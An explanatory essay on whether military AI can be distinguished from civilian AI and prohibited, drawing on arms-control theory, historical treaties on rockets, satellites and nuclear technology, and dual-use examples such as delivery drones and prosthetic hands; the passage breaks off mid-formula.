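# Can military AI be separated from civilian AI and prohibited?

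## What a ban on military AI would have to separate

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the AI that armed forces use, both in weapons and in related work such as reading drone footage, planning supply routes, translating intercepted messages and proposing targets. AI in general is software that recognises images, writes text or steers vehicles, and it mostly acquires these abilities from large amounts of data rather than from rules written by programmers. For more than a decade, campaigners and a growing number of governments have asked for bans or limits on some military uses of AI. These would be a form of arms control, in which states agree to restrict the development, production, possession or use of weapons.

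A ban has to distinguish what it forbids from what it allows. This is fairly easy for landmines, which have almost no civilian use. AI is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Boots and diesel are dual use too, so the term alone is little help in drawing the line, which depends on how much the civilian and military versions share and where they differ. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the American defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre, compares AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, and notes that private firms and research organisations do most of the development. The satellite navigation system GPS moved from military to public use. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023), an article in the Canadian disarmament journal The Ploughshares Monitor, describes AI as moving the other way, from companies that know their products might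 have military uses but do not design them for those uses.

Most of the proposals single out autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch (2025), a campaigning organisation, describes software that takes in data from cameras, radar or heat sensors, identifies a target, and fires without an operator's approval. A person has decided that an attack may happen, but the machine determines where, when and against what. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's V2U in this class, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that waits in the air for a target and then dives at it), in February 2025. How far it works without human control is less certain. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and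 Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, ranks Russia as the closest to full autonomy aboard a drone but holds that nobody has yet fielded it.

A program that plans supply routes for an army is military AI but not an autonomous weapon. A ban on military AI would therefore cover far more than a ban on autonomous weapons, and arguments against the broader ban often do not apply to the narrower one.

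### The layers of an AI system

Engineers describe an AI system as a technology stack, in which each layer depends on the one below. From the bottom up, the layers are chips, data centres, the base model, the adapted model, the software around it, and the machine or weapon that the software controls.

AI runs on specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units, that have no specifically military features. A state can still control who gets them, because chips are physical goods and a few countries control essential steps in their manufacture. The United States used that position in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Such controls separate buyers by country, but they do not separate civilian from military use within a country.

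Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, working together in data centres for weeks at a time. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing used to train the most advanced models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022. So much hardware in one place gives a regulator something to control, but the calculations are the same whatever the model is for. The regulator also loses this control once the model is trained, because running it takes far less computing than training it did, and someone who obtains a copy no longer needs the data centre that produced it.

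A base model is a large AI model trained on broad data, which developers then adapt to many tasks. Civilian and military users can use the same one. Lamberth and Scharre call models such as GPT-4 inherently dual use, because their general abilities come with ones that matter for security, such as helping with a cyberattack. Developers can also lose control over who uses such models. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto the web forum 4chan, and open equivalents of GPT-3 and of the image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals.

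Adapting a base model means training it further on narrower material, without repeating the expensive first stage. Weapons-specific material, such as labelled pictures of tanks, can first enter at this stage. But it doesn't have to, and a model with a narrow task can be as ambiguous between civilian and military use as a broad one. ADF Magazine, which covers African armed forces, describes a motion-activated "poacher cam" whose algorithm distinguishes humans from animals and which has contributed to at least one arrest. The researchers behind that account thought it fair to imagine a similar system being used against armed insurgents. The model would hardly have to change, since it would still be detecting people.

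The surrounding software turns a model's output into action. It determines which sensors to read, what counts as a match, whether a person must confirm, and what happens next. Much of what makes a system military is in this layer, including the target list, the rule about permission to fire, and the connection to the release mechanism. Bondar and Mande argue that the decision to kill is moving into this layer, as software that combines sensor feeds begins to assign targets to fleets of drones. They want the American definition of an autonomous weapon to cover such software as well as the drone that carries the explosive. They also note that NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI in national security from June 2026, treats AI as a layered stack.

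The top layer of the stack is the machine, which includes a frame, motor and battery and, in a weapon, a warhead and fuze. An outsider can recognise a warhead. The main difficulty with drawing a line anywhere in the stack is that the parts that are plainly AI have no features of a weapon, while a warhead would be a weapon even without AI.

### One drone, two cargoes

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has a compact illustration. A drone that takes medicine to a hospital when rain has cut the roads could later take an explosive to the same hospital, writes Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an article for TIME that he adapted from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The civilian half of the example exists. LSE's *Drones are not a panacea for Africa's healthcare problems* (2024) describes medical drones in Malawi and Ghana that use AI to find safe landing zones, choose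 routes and cope with extreme weather. Taken through the stack, the two flights compare like this:

| Layer | Medicine flight | Explosive flight | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Commercial processors | The same | Nothing |
| Data centres | Train the vision and routing models | The same | Nothing |
| Base model | General image recognition | The same | Nothing |
| Adapted model | Finds clear ground, reads the weather | The same | Nothing, or very little |
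| Software | Fly to the hospital, descend, release the load | The same | Perhaps the moment of release |
| Machine | Airframe and a parcel | Airframe, a bomb and a fuze | The cargo |

Kurzweil's drone example is a strong argument that AI components are dual use, but it shows less about bans than it seems to. Bombing a hospital is almost always a crime because the law of war protects hospitals, and that rule doesn't need to mention AI. The drone with the bomb is also not an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense, because a person picked the hospital. A treaty against autonomous weapons would therefore not cover the drone, whether or not it carried a bomb.

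Suppose instead that the drone's owner loads new software that makes it patrol a road, look for trucks of a certain type and drop the bomb when it finds one. The drone is now an autonomous weapon, though its chips and base model are unchanged. The adapted model has learned to recognise those trucks, but from the outside nobody could tell this drone from one that a pilot steers onto its target.

A drone that could carry a bomb may still need a good deal of work before an army would want to rely on it. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* reports that experts disagree about how easily civilian technology can be converted to military use, and warns that products designed for calmer settings may behave unpredictably in combat or expose their operators to cyberattack.

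### Four things a ban can target

A ban on military AI could target at least four things: a technology, a finished system, a way of using it, or a user.

A ban on the technology would restrict the AI itself, for example by forbidding models above a certain capability. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which tries to limit the spread of the underlying technology. Such a ban would apply before anyone decided what a drone would carry, so it would stop deliveries to the clinic in Malawi as well as military uses. Lamberth and Scharre think AI has already spread too widely for this approach, and liken a ban on all military AI to 19th-century states agreeing on "No industrialization". Kurzweil also thinks it is very difficult to usefully restrict any fundamental AI capability.

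The treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions instead forbid a finished system and leave the underlying chemistry and metalworking alone. Applied to AI, this approach would ban autonomous weapons. Delivery drones would stay legal, as would human-piloted drones that carry bombs. Software that helps a general plan an offensive would also stay legal, though many people would call it military AI. A milder version caps how many of a weapon each side may own, as the New START treaty did for nuclear arms.

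States can also allow a weapon but restrict its use. The Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited the bombardment of undefended cities from the air but did not prohibit aircraft. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) supports such restrictions for autonomous weapons, including limits on the kind of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Under these rules, the same drone can be used lawfully on one flight and unlawfully on another.

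Finally, a ban can apply to particular users. Read literally, "no AI for armed forces" is a ban of this kind, and it poorly matches the usual concern about military AI. It would stop an army medical corps from using an AI-piloted drone to fly blood to a field hospital, but it would not stop a police force or a private militia from arming an identical drone.

People who disagree about whether military AI can be banned are often talking about banning different things. Thomas Christian Bächle and Jascha Bareis, who write on autonomous weapons, take the broadest view. According to the summary printed above their essay, the boundary between civilian and military technology "no longer exists". Lamberth and Scharre think a total prohibition is unworkable, but that states could prohibit particular applications if the terms were clear and compliance could be checked. Human Rights Watch (2022) calls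 a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "feasible and achievable". It wants to prohibit those that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate the rest.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. One reason Bächle and Bareis give for their view, in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, is that the same systems serve many purposes, and nobody can predict them all. That is a strong point about base models, and Lamberth and Scharre accept most of it. Another reason is that AI allows violence to be automated, from identifying and tracking an enemy to engaging them, with no human involved. But Human Rights Watch proposes to base its rule on exactly that absence of a human, so Bächle and Bareis have, if anything, identified where a ban could draw the line.

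### Four tests for a line

Whatever a ban targets, the usefulness of its line between prohibited and permitted AI depends on whether someone can write it down, whether engineers can build it into the technology, whether other states can check it, and whether the parties will keep to it when a rival may cross it. Meeting one of these conditions is little evidence that the line meets the others.

A ban on "AI" would be hard to word because people do not agree on which software counts. "Autonomous weapon system" is easier to define. The Pentagon has had a definition since 2012, in its Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that this definition rests mainly on the human operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. It includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, according to the full text in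 DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

A few words can change which systems a definition covers. S. 4697, a U.S. Senate bill, defines autonomous weapon systems as those that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on their own, while the directive's wording is "select and engage". An air-defence battery that identifies aircraft by itself and then waits for an officer to choose one would meet the bill's definition but not the directive's. States have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the text that government experts adopted in Geneva in September 2026 contains a characterisation.

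Even a good definition of military AI does not by itself restrict what a machine can do. Kurzweil asks what discretion an AI should have if humans authorise it to stop an incoming nuclear attack, and observes that a system general enough to succeed would also be usable for offence. Narrower devices may be easier to restrict. Lamberth and Scharre suggest fixing approved code in read-only memory or in purpose-built circuits, so that later updates cannot change it. A manufacturer might use this method to confine a delivery drone to registered routes, although the owner could still attach a bomb and fly it along one of them.

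Verifying compliance is a separate problem. It depends on what arms control theorists call distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one. Inspectors who read the code would learn more, but if the forbidden ability lies in software, a state can install it after they leave, much faster than it could build a missile. Devices that monitor the software continuously might close that gap, but a routine update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alert that other states read as a violation. The operator's role makes the American definition fairly clear on paper, but these problems make that role one of the hardest things to verify from outside.

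Lamberth and Scharre suggest a way around this: regulate something visible instead of the feature that causes concern. States afraid of swarms of autonomous anti-personnel drones could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Such a rule would be easy to write and much easier to check than one that depends on software. But it would also ban the weapon that CSIS estimates now carries out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and it is hard to imagine either army giving it up when the other might keep it.

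That last worry, that holding back gives a rival an advantage, applies to any line on military AI, however well drawn. Governments can also push back when a company limits what they may do with its models. NSPM-11 requires American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly impose such limits, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Restraint does not always require a formal agreement, though. The United States and the Soviet Union both held back on deploying neutron bombs during the Cold War without one.

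## How arms control has fared with technologies that have civilian uses

Arms control is possible for technologies that also have civilian uses. States have limited warships, aircraft, long-range rockets and nuclear technology, all of which have civilian counterparts. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use. But the same governments that agreed on rockets failed three times to agree on anti-satellite weapons. Civilian uses are evidently a much greater obstacle to some agreements than to others.

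### Why states turn inspectors away

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016. Rivals could in principle agree to preserve the status quo and save the money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the usual explanation for why they don't, fear that the other side will cheat, can't be the whole explanation, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by allowing inspections. But an inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

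In their model, state B may arm in secret and state A tries to catch it. B keeps to a deal if cheating would cost it at least as much as it gains. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one attempt at secret arming succeeds, G is what B gains if it does (compared with being caught and punished), and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating. S is the value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most A can offer B for complying. B forfeits this reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails but A detects it, which A does with probability τ.

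B will therefore cheat if monitoring falls below a minimum level. That minimum is higher if B can arm quickly or if a civilian industry resembles the banned activity. It is also higher for an outright ban than for a cap. Coe and Vaynman give the example that a limit of zero nuclear weapons is harder to police than a limit of a hundred, because cheating on a limit of zero would shift the balance of power further.

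There is also a maximum to how open B can be. As B opens up, A learns things that would help it in a war, and at some point A would do better by attacking or out-arming B than by keeping the deal. If the minimum openness is above this maximum, no deal is possible, even though both sides would prefer one. In the model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, however strong the temptation to cheat.

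Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction looked like concealment to outsiders and contributed to the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, and again in the Cold War. The trade-off between transparency and security is important because the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but we can't tell from three settings how often it was the deciding obstacle.

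### Two measures of dual use

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make this trade-off severe. Because nearly every technology counts as "dual use", they replace that yes-or-no label with two measures, distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability determines how closely outsiders have to look. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A warship's guns and armour are visible from a distance, whereas some germs with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic.
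- **Development.** A weapon that needs its own machinery and production methods is harder to pass off as a civilian product.
- **Doctrine and deployment.** Armed forces may keep or use the military version in a recognisable way, such as burying missiles in silos.
- **Conversion time.** This is the time needed to turn a civilian capability into a usable military one. The longer it takes, the better the chance that others notice.

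Low distinguishability creates a detection problem, because states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch a violation.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Its two attributes are pervasiveness (the range of jobs the technology does) and marginal cost (what each further unit costs to develop and deploy). The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors learn by accident, which creates a disclosure problem. Suppose states agreed to limit armed drones and inspected civilian drone factories for violations. The inspectors would also learn how many military drones of other kinds the country could build in a war, and perhaps how its best commercial power systems work. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn very little about a country's tanks, because nuclear technology is less integrated.

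Combining the two measures gives four predictions, shown here with the number of historical cases in each group:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Best prospects, with few detection or disclosure problems (2 cases) | Modest prospects: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors may see (16 cases) |
| **Low distinguishability** | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (6 cases) | Worst prospects, a "dead zone" in which states need intrusive inspections and can't tolerate them (5 cases) |

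To test the predictions, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a vehicle for weapons, in the modern era. They started from existing lists of military and economic innovations and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They wrote a history of each of the resulting 24 technologies and used a published code book to score each technology as high or low on both measures. They split some technologies where the scores changed, which made 29 cases.

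The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached only one agreement on these technologies, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. In the group of 16, which includes aircraft, artillery and warships, states agreed on some limits in many cases.

The dataset is better evidence about what obstructs agreements than about the odds of getting one. Five cases are few, and the researchers who proposed the theory also designed the scoring. Several cases, including hypersonic vehicles and early firearms, count neither for nor against the theory because other factors made arms control unattractive. The prediction of "modest prospects" is also hard to disprove, since Vaynman and Volpe count the failed missile talks of 1964 as strong support for it and the successful nuclear inspections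 as support too. The individual histories are more persuasive, especially where a technology changed while the governments stayed the same.

### Rockets and satellites

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. At the time, the rockets that carried warheads closely resembled those that carried satellites. American intelligence had reported in 1962 that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. A missile freeze that did not cover space rockets would therefore have been easy to evade.

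In response, the United States proposed inspections. Each side would declare its factories for missiles and space boosters, announce how many boosters it planned to build and what each was for, and let observers examine every rocket before launch. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials had their own doubts. They warned internally that inspections might reveal details of American warheads, and concluded that opening such factories was not in the national interest.

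By the early 1970s, military missiles and space rockets had diverged. Armed forces wanted missiles that could survive an attack and launch at short notice in any weather, so they increasingly used solid fuel and moved the missiles into hardened silos and later onto mobile launchers. Space rockets grew larger to lift heavier loads. They mostly kept using liquid fuel and spent days being prepared on open pads at well-known sites. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, SALT I and SALT II, relied on each side's own means of observation.

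Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the same change to better spying from a distance, using the failed freeze and SALT I as their example. Against this kind of explanation, Vaynman and Volpe argue that the 1971 estimate was based on differences between the rockets, not on better satellites. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a silo reveals a missile only if someone can see the silo.

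Military rockets came to differ from civilian ones because militaries had needs that civilian users didn't share, not because anyone redesigned the rockets to help arms control. That difference could disappear again. Vaynman and Volpe note that China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers, and that in 2022 Iran tested a solid-fuel rocket for putting satellites into orbit.

Military and civilian space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. In 1966 American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit, and the United States was content to rely on its own intelligence to check compliance with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on them. During the 1970s, spacecraft became much better at manoeuvring and docking, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers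 discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to confirm this.

Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but by then satellites supported navigation, surveillance and precision strikes as well as commercial shipping, and the administration said the information inspections disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

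Bad relations between the superpowers, the obvious alternative explanation for the failure of the satellite talks, don't fit the timing well. The two governments signed SALT II in June 1979 while making little progress on satellites, and the satellite talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. They also signed a missile treaty with extensive inspections in 1987, at the start of the last failed round of satellite talks.

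Even without a treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had a tacit understanding to hold back from deploying anti-satellite weapons, according to Lamberth and Scharre. Vaynman and Volpe's dataset would tend to miss this kind of success because the outcomes it records are formal agreements.

### Reactors, warships and factories

Nuclear technology is the best evidence that states can control something whose military and civilian versions look alike. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a 1963 American estimate described the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme as scarcely distinguishable from a peaceful one. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore allowed states without nuclear weapons to produce nuclear material, as long as they let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they weren't using it for weapons.

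Superpower pressure helps explain why so many states accepted this. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the isolation of nuclear technology also made inspections tolerable. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they didn't mention any risk to other military secrets. They even saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

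How easy a ban is to check also depends on which step it covers. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning existing material into weapons. Production requires a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. Building the weapon is quick, could happen at many military bases, and can look like ordinary explosives testing. AI is similar, since training a leading base model takes a huge data centre while installing a finished model in a weapon does not. This is a problem for a ban on military AI, because training is the easiest step for outsiders to see, but civilian and military users share it.

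Under the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers could limit the tonnage of their fleets without inspections, because ordinary espionage was enough to monitor compliance. Merchant ships were common, but battleships could be recognised by their heavy armour and large guns, and shipyards built them by different methods.

Inspectors struggled to control general-purpose machinery after the First World War, when the Allies tried to stop German industry from making weapons. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods. Inspectors had instructions to separate general machinery from special equipment such as lathes for gun barrels, but often they couldn't. The firm Rheinmetall produced artillery under cover of railway work. Inspectors had to keep returning for surprise visits, which Germany accepted only because it had lost the war.

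### What the record implies for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any signs of their purpose buried in the code, so that checking them would require access to their inner workings. They also expect AI to spread so widely through armed forces and economies that states will refuse this access. AI would then belong in the dead zone, and attempts to control it would face "insurmountable challenges". *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise rates AI's civilian and military uses as "inseparable", while nuclear and chemical technology get "limited separability". That rating is its author's qualitative judgement, not a further test.

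AI is not one of the 29 cases. Vaynman and Volpe exclude anything that can't be a weapon or carry one, such as components, technologies that make other weapons better, logistics, and means of production. This rules out semiconductors, electricity, combustion engines and high-performance computers, and would seem to rule out AI models too. The forecast is therefore an extrapolation from finished weapons to something that goes inside them.

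In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe score a dozen of the excluded technologies, and most would fall in the dead zone. No treaty limits any of them, but Vaynman and Volpe don't count this as further support for their theory, because states had little reason to want such limits. By the same reasoning, the absence of treaties on electricity is weak evidence about AI, which some governments do want to limit.

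The comparison with electricity and engines can even be encouraging. Lamberth and Scharre point out that states in the industrial age tried to restrict poison gas, submarines and aircraft, but never tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the combustion engine. Many of these restrictions failed, but not because states couldn't define the weapons. The forecast is therefore more worrying for a treaty on AI models than for a treaty on a particular kind of weapon that uses them. A weapon treaty's prospects are still fairly worrying, because drones are already in the dead zone.

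*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), a paper from OpenAI, applies Vaynman and Volpe's ideas to base models. Hickey rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software and high for hardware. These ratings are also judgements, but they fit the comparison of the two drone flights, where the clearest difference was the bomb. Hickey concludes that states would do better to limit weapon platforms than models.

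Hickey also explains why more general models make the problem worse. Other states can infer an owner's intentions from a narrow system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American proposal to station Aegis missile defences in the Black Sea, because Aegis could help against Iranian missiles but not much against Russian ones. A system that could adapt to many kinds of missile would have been less reassuring. As models get better at unfamiliar tasks, they also become easier to convert to military use, which leaves others less time to notice the conversion.

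Hickey gives some reason to think that parts of military and civilian AI might grow apart, as military and civilian rockets did. A drone needs quick decisions from a model small enough to run on board, while an office assistant can use a distant data centre. That difference comes from what each user needs, so it might last without a treaty. But it wouldn't separate the AI used for military planning or weapons research, where armed forces want much the same abilities as companies and universities.

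Even if models differed clearly, inspectors would struggle to verify the difference. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let inspectors count missiles, read their serial numbers and watch their destruction. Hickey accepts that confirming which model a weapon runs would be much harder, because its owner can change the software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI has no accepted equivalent.

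Cold War negotiators cared about nuclear warheads, but outsiders could not easily see which missiles carried them. Several treaties therefore limited whole classes of missile, including some that might have carried ordinary explosives. These treaties are the precedent for prohibiting all small armed drones instead of only the autonomous ones, which are similarly hard to identify from the outside.

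### Limits on behaviour

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting AI's behaviour instead of its capabilities. States would agree on what a system may do and then watch what it does, so nobody would need to inspect the algorithm. But they could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

Lamberth and Scharre give the example of rules for how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union about incidents at sea. They acknowledge that a software update could quickly change a ship's behaviour. Rules about behaviour fail where outsiders can't see it, as with AI in nuclear command systems.

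The larger difficulty is that rules on use have a poor record in wartime. Before the First World War, maritime law required submarines to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking it. Germany initially tried to comply, but surfacing exposed its submarines to attack by even lightly armed merchant ships. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both refrained from bombing cities, until German aircraft bombed central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in response and the restraint collapsed. Lamberth and Scharre find that states have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. So limits on behaviour may be among the hardest to keep, even though they may be the easiest to verify. They look most promising for peacetime encounters, where a mistake doesn't immediately lose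 a battle.

### Monitoring the data centres

Some researchers are more hopeful about controlling computing power, because large data centres are physical and hard to hide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises work by Baker, who compared AI with nuclear arms control and thought verification might be manageable if it concentrated on chips. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree with Vaynman and Volpe that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But they make an exception for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that building it would require the largest data centres, which would distinguish the project from most civilian AI. Superintelligence also isn't part of any country's economy yet, because it hasn't been built.

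This is a good reason to think others would notice such a project, but a weaker reason to think they would know its purpose, because companies also train very large models to sell. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing. A limit on the largest training runs would also restrict both civilian and military AI, and it would not cover a small targeting model.

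*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them. Both could keep developing AI, but neither would surprise the other. Daley places AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips is a visible industrial installation, but it may serve a company's customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To confirm the size of one training run, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, connections between chips, and network traffic. The answers could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

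The natural response is to collect less data and analyse it better, perhaps with AI, but Daley objects that better analysis also extracts more secrets. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring, the same reports might show when its next model is due. States that hand over data now also have to worry about what future AI systems could infer from it.

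Fear of spying can create a vicious circle. A state that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state cite this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers came from political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

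Coe and Vaynman's model helps show when Daley's worry is justified. Better monitoring makes a deal easier if it catches more cheating without revealing much else, and harder if it exposes secrets faster than it improves detection. Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that they can separate evidence of compliance from everything else and that the inspected state can check what information has left the site. Engineers are working on ways to identify what a data centre is computing without exposing the details, but Daley considers it conjecture that such methods would work against a hostile state.

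The detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery, also has to be shorter than the training run. If monitors discover a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model, they can no longer prevent much.

### Conditions beyond the technology

Technology only partly explains any of these outcomes. Lamberth and Scharre divide the conditions for successful arms control into whether states want it and whether they can achieve it. In deciding whether they want it, states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising they think it is. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have had much more success banning chemical weapons because chemical weapons are less useful. Most restraint in war has also depended on the fear that an enemy would respond in kind.

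Whether arms control is achievable depends on clear rules, states' ability to comply with them and verify that others do, and the number of countries that have to agree. The number of countries is a problem for AI, which is already spread among many countries and companies, whereas for most of the Cold War two governments could settle the important questions between themselves. Timing may be more favorable, at least for some weapons. States have banned several weapons in advance, including nuclear weapons on the seabed, and Lamberth and Scharre think that this can be easier before armed forces depend on a weapon.

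Political changes can also create opportunities for arms control that one could not predict from the technology alone. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement between adversaries possible.

Arms control agreements have also ended or been weakened because of politics, not because missiles had become harder to tell apart from space rockets. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe as abandoned, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency process.

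## Prosthetic limbs and brain implants as test cases

On 9 May 2014 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the DEKA Arm, a battery-powered prosthetic arm. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had funded much of its development. That month, the United Nations held its first debate on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. *Should scientists be prosecuted for killings carried out by their armed robots?* (Brooks, 2014), a New Statesman article, linked the two events. Brooks described the arm's control system as AI that learns to translate electrical signals from muscles into delicate movements. He argued that a program for identifying a target and deciding whether to fire at it is in effect the same programming as the arm's.

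If Brooks is right, a ban on military AI must either leave this programming alone or take it away from amputees.

Brooks's example has a factual problem, because most early users steered the DEKA Arm with their feet. Sensors clipped to their shoes detected how they tilted each foot, and each direction produced a preset arm movement. According to *User experience of controlling the DEKA Arm with EMG pattern recognition*, all earlier studies of the arm had used foot sensors as the main control. Learned muscle control came later, as a prototype, and at first it did worse. In *EMG pattern recognition compared to foot control of the DEKA Arm*, Resnik, Acluche and colleagues (2018) studied 25 amputees who used foot sensors and 11 who used muscle control. Among people who had lost an arm below the elbow, the muscle-control group was less dexterous, despite averaging 22 hours of training against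 the foot-control group's 14. The groups were small and the researchers did not assign people at random, so this is weak evidence about muscle control in general. Brooks's argument doesn't depend on the DEKA Arm, since other artificial hands do work the way he described.

### From a muscle signal to a grip

When someone tries to close a missing hand, the remaining forearm muscles still contract and produce a voltage at the skin, typically at most 5 thousandths of a volt. *Deep learning approach to control of prosthetic hands with electromyography signals* (Jafarzadeh, Hussey and Tadesse, 2019) describes a system that turns this voltage into movement. Eight electrodes pick up the signal. A circuit amplifies it, usually 500 to 2,000 times, and the system takes 2,000 readings a second from each electrode. A neural network receives the last tenth of a second of readings (1,600 numbers) and scores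 each of 15 hand positions. A look-up table converts the chosen position into a command for the motors.

In older systems, engineers decided which features of the signal to measure, such as its average size or how often it crossed zero. This network instead learns the features from recordings of eight people holding each position. Jafarzadeh and colleagues note that object detection and autonomous driving had already moved to the same training approach.

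The network sometimes predicts the wrong position, so the system stores its last five predictions and acts on any position that appears at least three times. If each prediction has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, Jafarzadeh and colleagues calculate that this lowers the error rate to 0.1 percent. Their formula leaves out the number of ways that three of five predictions can be wrong, and including it gives an error rate of up to about 0.9 percent. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but a sweaty or shifted electrode could spoil several predictions in a row. Storing more predictions would reduce errors but make the hand slower to respond.

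A prosthesis with a camera is a closer match to a targeting system. Vasile, Maiettini and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Wrist Control on the Hannes Prosthesis*, put a camera in the palm of an artificial arm called Hannes. Their software adapts DINOv2, a base model for images, to recognise the parts of household objects. As the wearer reaches for an object, the software finds it in the picture and turns the wrist to keep it in the centre. In simplified form, the rule for moving the wrist is:

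joint speed = −λ × M × (s − s*)

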